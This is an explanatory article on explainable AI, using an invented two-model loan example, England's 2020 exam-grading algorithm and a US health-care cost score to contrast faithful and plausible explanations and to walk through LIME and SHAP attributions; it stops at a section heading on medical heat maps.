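# Explanations of AI decisions and whether the decisions follow people's criteria

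## How an AI system decides about a person

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of how a computer system arrived at a particular output, for example why it scored one loan applicant below another or flagged a scan as a likely tumour. The research field that produces these accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. The name is fairly recent, but people have needed such explanations for about as long as the systems have existed. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) cites MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that already had a substantial component for explaining its advice. People ask for explanations partly because they hope to check that a system used their criteria, meaning the considerations they want the decision based on and the weight they want each to have. An explanation can be accurate even if the system used criteria those people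 would reject.

Lending is a useful example because the decision is usually based on a number. According to the Federal Reserve, large retail stores and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and most of the largest US banks and card issuers did so by the end of the 1970s. Lenders have since adopted newer techniques for the same task. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), credit risk modelling ranked second among uses of AI in risk and compliance, at 54%, behind fraud detection.

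### Features, target, score and threshold

A lender's scoring system takes in facts about a person, called features, such as income, savings or the number of missed payments. The target is what the lender wants to know but cannot yet observe, typically whether the person will repay. A model is the rule that turns the features into an estimate of the target, normally a single number called the score. Developers seldom write the rule by hand. They collect records of past borrowers whose outcomes they know, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that fits those records.

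Whoever builds a credit score has to decide what counts as repaying. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, explains in *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* that it takes features from a consumer's credit file at one date, then uses the same consumer's file 24 months later to class them as a good or bad payer. Consumers with no repayment history in that window have no outcome to learn from. VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017) is more exact about what scores built on credit-bureau data predict, which is the likelihood of falling 90 days or more behind on any obligation in the next 24 months. The article adds that such scores are not designed to predict whether someone can afford the loan they have applied for, which is probably what many applicants assume they measure.

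A score also describes a group. If 80 of every 100 past borrowers with a certain set of features repaid, the best available estimate of the next such borrower's chance of repaying is 0.8, whether or not that person will repay. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, compares the ideal score to a lookup table that gives the frequency of the outcome for each combination of features. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice there is too little data to fill in the table, and learning algorithms approximate it.

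The same chapter warns against reading the list of features as a list of the considerations that affect the decision. If a developer deletes sex from the inputs, many of the remaining features may still correlate slightly with it, and enough of them together can predict it well. A learning algorithm can then use those features to arrive at essentially the same rule it would have learned with sex included.

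To turn a score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold, the score above which it approves the loan. The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant repays, *G* the bank's gain on a repaid loan and *L* its loss on a default. Lending is profitable on average when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *G*). If gain and loss are equal, the threshold is one half. If a default costs nine times what a good loan earns, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the bank will turn away people who have an 85% chance of repaying. This calculation doesn't include the harm that a mistaken refusal does to the applicant unless the bank chooses to add it.

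### A refused loan, in numbers

A small invented model makes these terms concrete. It has three features, with income and savings in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × savings − 10 × missed payments

The bank approves anyone who scores 30 or more. One applicant scores below 30 and is compared with a second person, the reference applicant.

| | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
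|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 40 | 4 | 1 | 20 + 8 − 10 = 18 | refused |
| Reference applicant | 50 | 8 | 0 | 25 + 16 − 0 = 41 | approved |

The applicant is 12 points below the threshold and 23 points below the reference applicant. These points are not probabilities, and they do not need to be. The body mass index is also a score of this kind. It combines height and weight into one number, and a doctor may treat everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes, although nobody derived the index from data on diabetes.

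This rule is model A. Model B is identical except that it counts missed payments only when savings are below 5. The applicant has savings of 4, so the missed payment counts and the score is again 18. The reference applicant has missed no payments and again scores 41. Someone who saw only these two people and their scores could not tell the models apart, but for some people the difference decides the loan. For example, someone with an income of 40, savings of 6 and one missed payment scores 22 under model A and 32 under model B.

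Martens and colleagues note that an AI system may combine several models and usually adds business rules, such as lists of cases to accept or reject outright. A bank might refuse an applicant under one of these rules regardless of the model's score, and an explanation of the score would not give the reason for the refusal.

### Advising a person and deciding alone

A bank can use the same model in two ways. It may show the score of 18 to a loan officer, who reads the file, perhaps phones the applicant, and makes the decision. Or it may have the software refuse the loan automatically based on the score, without any employee seeing the case. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that Affirm, a US company that lends to shoppers at the moment of purchase, now runs a new underwriting model in real time at checkouts.

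Financial firms have been more cautious with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of these firms used agents to support decisions and 22% used agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the coming year for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes.

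A person with formal authority may simply follow the score, so an organisation chart is not enough to establish which arrangement is in force. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. The lender did not have the factors or the weights, so on SCHUFA's view the company that made the decision could not explain the score.

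The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court relied on the referring German court's account that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). What people do with a score therefore matters more than their job titles. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports a related complaint from a workshop of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. One participant said that government officials who check whether farmers comply with rules grow sceptical of a model's usefulness if they cannot override its prediction about an individual.

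### What each party wants from an explanation

A stakeholder is anyone who makes, uses, oversees or is affected by a decision. The refused loan has at least four: the applicant, the loan officer, the bank and the regulator. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts stakeholders by what they know and what they are trying to do. Because stakeholders differ in these ways, one explanation will rarely serve them all.

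The applicant typically knows little about lending or machine learning, and wants to understand the refusal and either contest it if it is wrong or learn what to change if it is right. Martens and colleagues separate two questions that an applicant may easily confuse: why the system denied the credit, and why the applicant is not creditworthy. An explanation of the model covers only the first. In the example, the missed payment took 10 points off the applicant's score, and that remains true even if the payment was missed because of the bank's error and shows nothing about the applicant's reliability. Applicants also differ in what they can do with an explanation. In a workshop run by Bhatt and colleagues, participants discussed a tool for screening rental applications. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use its reasons to improve their next attempt, while already disadvantaged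 applicants stayed stuck in a cycle of rejections.

A loan officer knows lending well but knows little about the model, and must decide, usually under time pressure, whether to accept its score in a particular case. A list of the features that affected the score may help, as may a measure of the model's confidence. Bhatt and colleagues suggest showing a mortgage approver which applicants, or preferably which features of an applicant, the model is uncertain about, so that the approver knows when to step in.

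The bank's developers want to find faults in the model, its managers want customers and staff to accept the results, and the firm as a whole wants to keep its scoring rule secret. These aims conflict. Telling an applicant that a monthly income above $3,000 would have secured the loan is helpful and brief, but Martens and colleagues use this statement as an example of an explanation that reveals the bank's proprietary cut-off.

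Regulators care less about a single refusal than about the pattern across thousands and whether the bank is telling the truth. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of machine-written credit explanations, describes the supervisor's concern as whether the stated reason is the one that determined the decision. Applicants can seldom check this, but a regulator with access to the model can, at least in principle, so regulators have stricter demands for an explanation than applicants do.

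### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two ways to explain a system's score. One is to use a readable model, also called an interpretable model, whose rule a person can follow. Model A is readable because the applicant can redo the sum on paper and see where the 18 comes from. The other is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. For instance, a program might feed a complicated model thousands of slightly altered applications, measure how the score changes, and report that the missed payment lowered this applicant's score the most.

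Lenders turn to post-hoc methods because many of their models are too large to read. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, as the dominant technique on credit benchmarks, and says institutions are unwilling to give up the trees' lead over simple weighted formulas. Affirm's new model is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and no shopper or shop assistant could trace a refusal through it by hand. A post-hoc method is separate from the model it explains, so its explanation may not match what the model did. One participant at the 2020 workshop said of such methods that "we do not know if we can trust that the explanation reflects reality".

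An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. "A missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 10 points" is faithful to model A but not to model B, although both models gave this applicant the same score. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that cites "employment stability" when its model does not use any such feature. Most people would accept that reason because steady work seems relevant to repaying a loan.

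A faithful explanation may sound absurd. If a model had learned to add points for applications sent on weekday mornings, any loan officer would think an accurate explanation of this was a mistake, even though the bank would learn something important about its model from it. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but checking whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the model, which the people who most need the explanation often cannot do.

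Language models, which state their reasons in ordinary prose, are now used alongside score-based models in these decisions. Banks let AI tools score business borrowers and draft the memos loan committees rely on, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Some developers use a language model only to turn the numerical output of a post-hoc method into sentences. Others also use it to make the decision. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) presents a language model tuned to judge mortgage applications and explain the result, with accuracy close to that of strong tree-based models. Such explanations are just as easy to read when they have no basis in what produced the decision.

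## Explaining a decision, justifying it and making it on the right criteria

Suppose the bank correctly tells the refused applicant that one missed payment took 10 points off the score. The applicant can accept this explanation and still have objections that a clearer one would not answer. Perhaps the bank had no right to count the missed payment, because its own error caused it. Even if the bank did have the right, the applicant may find it absurd that one missed payment should offset 20,000 of income, as it does in model A.

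An explanation describes how a model reached a decision. A justification gives reasons why the decision is right under a norm, such as a statute, a lending policy or a principle of fairness. Those reasons do not depend on how the decision was reached, so even a refusal decided by a coin toss could be justified. Alignment is the extent to which decisions agree with a particular stakeholder's criteria. The stakeholder must be named, because the same refusal can agree with the bank's criteria and conflict with the applicant's.

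Explaining a decision, justifying it and making it on the right criteria do not guarantee one another. A bank can accurately explain why it refused a loan even when the refusal was unlawful. It can also defend a refusal under its lending policy without knowing how its software arrived at the score, which is why the proposed legal standard of "justifiable AI" differs from explainable AI. A refusal that the law allows may still rest on a weighting of criteria that most applicants would reject.

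### Agreement in outcomes and agreement in reasons

Decisions can agree with a person's criteria in their outcomes alone, or in their reasons as well. Suppose a loan officer whose criteria are exactly those of model A uses model B, which counts missed payments only when savings are below 5. The officer and model B agree about the refused applicant, the reference applicant and everyone who has never missed a payment. But the officer would refuse the person in the earlier example with savings of 6 and one missed payment, whom model B approves.

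If the bank had tested model B only on the first few kinds of applicant, it would have found perfect agreement. Listing the features each model uses would not have revealed the difference either, because both use the same three. Two decisions are made for the same reasons only if they rest on the same considerations, given the same relative weight and combined in the same way.

The practical argument for caring about the reasons behind a decision is that they carry over to new cases, while a record of outcomes that match people's criteria covers only the cases in the record. Some people also care about reasons for their own sake. If a bank refuses an applicant because of their neighbourhood, the applicant has grounds for complaint even when their income would have led to the same refusal.

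### Where criteria enter a system

Somebody's criteria enter a scoring system in four places, whether or not anyone thinks of them as criteria at the time.

| Place | The bank's choice in the example | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | whether the borrower repays | how much profit the borrower brings |
| Features | income, savings, missed payments | the same three, plus rent paid on time |
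| Weights | one missed payment offsets 20,000 of income | one missed payment offsets 5,000 of income |
| Threshold | 30 | 18 |

The learning algorithm derives the weights from past records and the target, so whoever picks the target also largely determines the weights.

A typical explanation of the applicant's score would break down the 23 points that separate it from the reference applicant's: 10 for the missed payment, 8 for lower savings and 5 for lower income. This covers the features and the weights, but not the model's target or the bank's threshold. If the bank had trained the model to predict profit instead of repayment, and the algorithm had arrived at the same three weights, the explanation would be identical. In practice the weights would probably differ somewhat, because a borrower who pays late and incurs fees can earn a bank more than one who repays early. But an applicant who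 saw only one breakdown could not tell which target the bank had used. Similarly, if the bank lowered the threshold to 18, the applicant would get the loan, but the breakdown would stay the same.

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) argues for a wider notion of explanation. Her example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. She observes that most technical work addresses how the algorithm reaches its decision or which of Nora's features mattered. Nora could also ask why the developers chose those features to represent her, and what would have happened if the training data had reflected a different idea of a successful employee. The answers describe the system's design, and Kasirzadeh counts them as part of the explanation of the individual decision. A bank could give this kind of explanation in one sentence: "We trained this score to predict profit."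 The applicant would then know the criterion, but the bank would still need to justify it.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. It still wanted pupils to receive grades, in a distribution similar to earlier years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to submit a grade for every pupil in every subject and to rank the pupils. The teachers' grades were generous. At A level, the exams that decide most university places, they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others, so Ofqual adjusted the grades with a statistical model.

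Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the method step by step. For each school, subject and grade, the model calculated the percentage of pupils who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here *c* is the percentage of the school's pupils who reached the grade in recent years. The predictions *p*, for those past pupils, and *q*, for the current group, come from national data on how earlier exam results relate to later ones. The difference between them raises the school's record if the current group is stronger than the past pupils and lowers it if the group is weaker. The factor *r* shrinks this correction if many pupils have no earlier results on file.

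Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 pupils in the subject. In earlier years, 95.5% of its pupils had achieved at least an E, the lowest pass. With *q* at 97.5, *p* at 95.9 and *r* at 0.89, *P* is 96.9%, which leaves 3.1% of the group, or about one pupil, below a pass. The pupil the teachers ranked 35th therefore received a provisional U (ungraded), before a final national adjustment of the grade boundaries. This pupil's own earlier results affected the grade only as part of the group's results, and the teacher's grade was not used for a group of this size. Teachers' grades carried more weight only where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting past years.

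This explanation was unusually complete for an automated decision. Anyone with the data could have recalculated a school's grades. When choosing between candidate models, Ofqual had considered how easily it could explain each one to schools. In its spring consultation, 89% of respondents had agreed with the model's aims (Ofqual, 2020). A film and a factsheet followed in July, but Ofqual withheld the precise details until results day so that schools could not work out their grades early (*Letter to Heads of centre*, 2020).

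The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades. Protests followed, and three days after the A-level results came out, Ofqual decided to stop using the calculated grades as the sole basis for results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

Ofqual's justification was that, without an adjustment, pupils at schools that graded cautiously would have lost out to pupils at schools that graded generously. But its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept the system. In testimony that the House of Commons Education Committee published in *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Taylor asked the MPs to imagine 1,000 pupils, each with an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would get a B in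 the exam. A model that reproduces this total must give 200 of them a B without an exam, although all 1,000 can reasonably think of themselves as A students. Ofqual's criterion of fairness across a population differed from the one pupils applied to their own grades.

Other causes probably contributed to the revolt, including the fact that so many grades fell. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the grading models in all four UK nations, identifies a perception that the models disadvantaged poorer pupils as a key cause. The regulators' own analyses had found no widening of the gaps between groups. Full disclosure did not settle that dispute, because each side used a different comparison and the published formula could not determine which was fair. The committee's chair cited government figures on grades of C and above,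 in which calculated grades fell short of teachers' grades by 10.42% for poorer pupils and 8.34% for richer ones. Taylor replied that strong candidates from disadvantaged communities had done relatively better under the adjusted grades than under the teachers' grades.

In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman cites the episode as evidence that understanding how a biased system works does little to create trust. That seems right, but trust may be the wrong measure. Once pupils knew that their school's past results had shaped their grades, they had something specific to object to, and political pressure changed the policy within days. At most, the explanation helped pupils see that the grades did not follow their criteria.

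### A health-care score that predicted cost

US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to select patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

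The developers had excluded race from the features, but in data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, the researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

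The cause was that the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers link to barriers to getting care and to Black patients' dealings with the health system. The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

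An explanation of one patient's score would have revealed almost nothing of this. The inputs were insurance claims, which include data such as diagnoses, medications and past costs. A faithful explanation might have listed kidney disease, two hospital stays and last year's bills, which a doctor would have found medically sensible. But it would have covered only that patient, so it could not have shown that an equally sick patient with smaller bills ranked lower. Doctors who reviewed patients' records alongside the scores corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the researchers estimate that random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

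Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing scores with a separate measure of health. They could trace its cause because they knew the target, which outside researchers usually don't. Telling a doctor or patient the target, which Kasirzadeh would count as part of the explanation, would have given them the first clue. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost in a trial version reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

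Whether cost was the wrong criterion depends on the stakeholder. The programmes existed partly to save money, and the researchers call the manufacturer's choice reasonable. Cost would have worked well for an insurer who wanted to find expensive patients, but poorly for a doctor who wanted to find the sickest ones.

### An opaque system that always agrees with you

Pupils and patients had reason to dislike the decisions in these two cases. In a thought experiment without that complication, a loan officer has a system that always reaches the decision the officer would have reached after studying the file, but nobody can explain how it does so. By stipulation, the outcomes perfectly match the officer's criteria.

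A real officer could know only that the system had agreed on, say, 1,000 past files, not that it always would. If those files were a random sample, the officer could be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement was below about 0.3%. That is strong evidence, but only about applicants from the same population. After a recession or a move into a new market, the record would be much weaker evidence that the system would still agree. An explanation could help by showing whether the system used the officer's reasons or other reasons that had happened to lead to the same decisions.

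Suppose the officer is also certain about every future case, and an explanation then shows that the system relied on neighbourhood all along. No decision would change. If the officer is still troubled, they want alignment in reasons, a preference that survey researchers have begun to study. An officer who isn't troubled wants only alignment in outcomes and has no further use for the explanation.

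The applicant may see it differently. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that an official who approves an opaque system's output without knowing the reasons acts as the system's instrument. If asked for a reason, the official can say only that the AI recommended the decision. The officer in the thought experiment could avoid this by studying each file and forming their own reasons, but then the system would save no work.

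### The argument from explanations to aligned decisions

The hope that explanations will bring decisions into line with people's criteria rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. People judge better with the explanation than without it.
3. The explanation reveals when the system has used the wrong criteria.
4. Someone can act on what it reveals, by overriding the decision, contesting it or changing the system.

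If all four steps hold, explanations lead to decisions that people would endorse, but each step can fail separately. For the health-care score, the third step would have failed even with a perfectly faithful explanation of an individual case. The exam pupils could not appeal against their teacher's grade or ranking, so for most of them the fourth step depended on public protest.

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) makes a strong practical case for explainability. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the decision after seeing the system's output, so an accurate system does not ensure accurate decisions. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of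 the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the two disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters with a more accurate system put in less effort and chose worse than recruiters with a less accurate one. If people could see why a system gave its advice, they would have some basis for deciding when to follow it.

Explanations should also help after a decision. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure if the bank discloses its data, but to dispute the reasoning, such as how heavily a missed payment counted, the applicant has to know what it was. Developers, too, can repair a fault more easily if they understand it. More generally, Buijsman argues that people put considerable effort into giving and assessing reasons when the stakes are high, and that they probably would not do so unless it improved their decisions.

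Buijsman acknowledges a gap in this argument. In most experiments, the common kinds of explanation have improved people's decisions little or not at all. Buijsman answers that participants in these experiments did not come to understand the system any better, so the results provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. A few studies with explanations designed for a particular task did find less overreliance. The answer is reasonable, but until better methods have more evidence, the second step rests largely on an analogy with human reason-giving.

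### The case for tested performance

Several philosophers deny that anyone needs the explanation. Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by a reliable AI system even if nobody can explain the dose. London (2019) points out that medicine has often relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood. London argues that if hospitals prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo needless tests. Krishnan (2020) extends the argument to discrimination, which an auditor can detect from the distribution of outcomes without knowing how the model works.

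According to Buijsman, all three contain the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. For example, a criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the procedure is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough. On this view, the four-step argument is needlessly indirect, because an institution that wants good decisions should measure how good its decisions are.

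The health-care case gives Krishnan's view considerable support, because comparing outcomes exposed the bias, which explaining individual scores would not have done. It also shows a limitation of the view, since a test that uses the wrong target will favour a system that uses the same one. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

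Durán and Jongsma can reply that they mean more by reliability than a good test result. Durán's account also draws on expert knowledge of whether an output is a sound basis for the decision. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail on that ground, even if it did well in tests. This is a good reply, but in making it they concede that somebody must justify the target before the accuracy figures are meaningful.

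### Whether institutions owe people reasons

Other philosophers think good outcomes would not be enough, even if everyone agreed on how to measure them. Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules to pursue their goals under them, and they need to know what happened before they can hold someone accountable for a mistake. Vaassen (2022) makes a similar argument from people's ability to shape their own lives, and Chan (2023) from the respect that doctors owe their patients. Lazar (2024) argues that whoever runs a system that allocates loans or benefits has power over the people it assesses, and that in a democracy this power has to be legitimate as well as beneficial.

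Brand and Nannini argue that a duty binds people who could in principle change places. A business owner who demands that a bank judge a loan application on its merits must accept that the bank employee could make the same demand if their roles were reversed. Both must therefore be able to give and assess reasons. An AI system cannot change places with anyone, so the duty stays with the employee, who needs an explanation of the system's output to fulfil it.

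A defender of tested performance can answer that much of this does not require explaining each decision. An institution could publish what its system is meant to achieve, which target it uses, how accurate it is and how it treats different groups. In the health-care case, such a notice would have disclosed that the target was cost. Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, accepts that it lets people challenge a system as a whole but gives them little help with a mistake in their own case.

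As a compromise, Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision instead of the model. An opaque system might, for example, flag missing documents or unusual entries in a loan file, and the loan officer would then decide for reasons they can state. On this view, institutions should avoid systems whose output is practically the decision itself, with a person merely checking it. This would satisfy many of those who think reasons are owed, but it rules out the arrangement that saves banks the most labour. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produced better results, even after accounting for the difficulties of human oversight, the argument from outcomes would favour using it.

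The two camps therefore disagree most sharply about cases in which an explanation would change no outcome. For a defender of tested performance, an explanation is worthless in these cases. For Vredenburgh and Lazar, the institution still owes one, and this obligation makes the first of the four steps more important. A bank that gives a plausible but false reason has not met the obligation, because the applicant will plan around something that never affected the decision.

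## Explaining by the inputs that moved the score

Feature attribution is one of the most common kinds of post-hoc explanation. It gives each input a number for its share in the model's result, like the earlier breakdown of the 23-point difference between the applicant and the reference applicant. Model A's rule gives these numbers directly, but for a model too complicated to read, a program has to calculate them.

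### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method named LIME. A complicated model may follow no simple rule overall and still behave simply among cases that closely resemble the one in question. LIME estimates that local rule in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by changing an applicant's income or deleting words from a text.
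2. Run the complicated model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to these outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimizes L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the complicated model and π measures how close each copy is to the original. L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of *f* and *g*, each multiplied by the copy's closeness. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which can be a strict limit on the number of features *g* uses.

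The result depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant. Suppose a program explains the refused loan with copies whose savings lie between 3,000 and 4,900. Model B counts missed payments throughout that range, so it behaves exactly like model A, and LIME finds the same weights for both: 0.5 for income, 2 for savings and −10 for a missed payment. These weights are accurate for people very like the applicant, but they are wrong about model B for someone with savings of 6,000. If the copies have savings of up to 10,000, a missed payment affects the score of some copies but not others, and LIME gives it an intermediate weight that is wrong for both groups.

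Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model is highly irregular even close to the case. A developer can give readers some warning of this by reporting, along with the weights, how well the simple model fits the copies.

LIME has nevertheless exposed models that used the wrong criteria. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that for one post the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem because the test posts contained the same irrelevant words.

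### Shapley values and SHAP

The other well-known method, SHAP, borrows from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a profit among the people who earned it together. Each person receives the average amount they add on joining the group, taken over every order in which the group could have assembled. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted this idea to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the same rule to divide the difference between the score being explained and a reference score among the model's input features.

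The share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The terms have the following meanings:

- *n* is the number of features, which is three in the loan example.
- *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*, and |S| is how many features it contains. The sum Σ runs over all such sets, including the empty one.
- *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values.
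- The second bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* also switches to the applicant's value.
- The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* switch before *i* does.

For model A the order makes no difference. Switching income from 50 to 40 always lowers the score by 5 points, switching savings from 8 to 4 always lowers it by 8, and adding the missed payment always lowers it by 10.

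For model B the order matters, because a missed payment counts only when savings are below 5. In three of the six possible orders, savings switch first and lower the score by 8 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 10. In the other three orders, the missed payment comes first and doesn't change the score, since savings are still 8. When savings then fall to 4, the score drops by 18, with 8 from the lower savings and 10 because the missed payment now counts. The average is −13 for savings and −5 for the missed payment.

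| | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −5 | −8 | −10 | −23 |
| Model B | −5 | −13 | −5 | −23 |

Both rows add up to the full gap between 41 and 18. In model B, low savings and a missed payment together cause a 10-point loss that neither would cause alone, and Shapley's rule splits it equally between them. An equal split is reasonable, but the bank's software doesn't divide the 10 points that way.

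The applicant will probably read the largest number as the reason for the refusal. In model A that is the missed payment, but without it the score would be 28, which is still a refusal. In model B the missed payment's attribution is only −5, but removing it would also raise the score by 10, to 28. The attributions correctly divide the difference between two people's scores among the inputs, but they don't show what would happen if this applicant changed one thing.

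Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP on the grounds that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference in scores. A feature that is absent from the case must receive nothing. If a developer changes the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrected parts of the original proof and established uniqueness by adding a symmetry condition. Shapley values are therefore the only choice for someone who accepts the conditions, but the theorem does not show whether the conditions are what an applicant or a regulator needs.

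### The choice of reference

In the table, the reference is one approved applicant. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with the average person in its records, who has an income of 44, savings of 3 and 0.5 missed payments. Model A gives this average person a score of 23. The applicant's attributions become −2 for income, +2 for savings and −5 for the missed payment. Savings counted against the applicant by 8 points in the table, but now they count in the applicant's favour. Both lists are correct for the same model and applicant, but they use different references.

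*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes two ways to fill in the features outside *S*. One draws their values from the records without regard to the applicant's other features, which can create implausible people, such as a pensioner aged 19. The other draws them only from people who share the applicant's features in *S*. Both give the same attributions if the features are independent, but features in lending rarely are.

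This choice affects what an attribution can reveal about criteria. A model might receive an applicant's neighbourhood but ignore it, in a city where people from some neighbourhoods earn less. The method that respects this pattern gives a poor neighbourhood a negative share because it lowers the expected score, although the model never used it. The method that ignores the pattern correctly gives neighbourhood zero. But it would also give zero if the model had pieced together the same information from other features, and an applicant who objects to being judged by neighbourhood would want to know that. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) report in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the most widely used SHAP software ignores such patterns, mainly because the calculation is much simpler.

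Even that version takes a lot of computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that an exact calculation averages over every combination of features and is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. The number of combinations grows from 8 with three features to more than a billion with 30. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, although faster exact methods exist for some models, including those built from decision trees.

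### Uses in credit and medicine

SHAP appeals to lenders who want both the accuracy of a complicated model and a list of reasons for each refusal. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024), which seeks an approach that complies with regulation, presents Shapley values for this purpose. LIME can also produce such a list, but because it samples randomly, it may give different reasons when run twice on the same application.

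Medical researchers have used attributions for intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and prognosis, and the design of clinical trials (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*). For trial design, Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to judge which eligibility rules for cancer trials affected the measured benefit of treatment. They took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect, which would suggest that a trial could drop the rule and admit more patients.

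These are research applications, and they do not show how many clinics or banks use the methods every day. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (October 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues still counted SHAP among the most widely used post-hoc methods and cited medicine as one of its high-stakes uses.

### Heat maps for medical images

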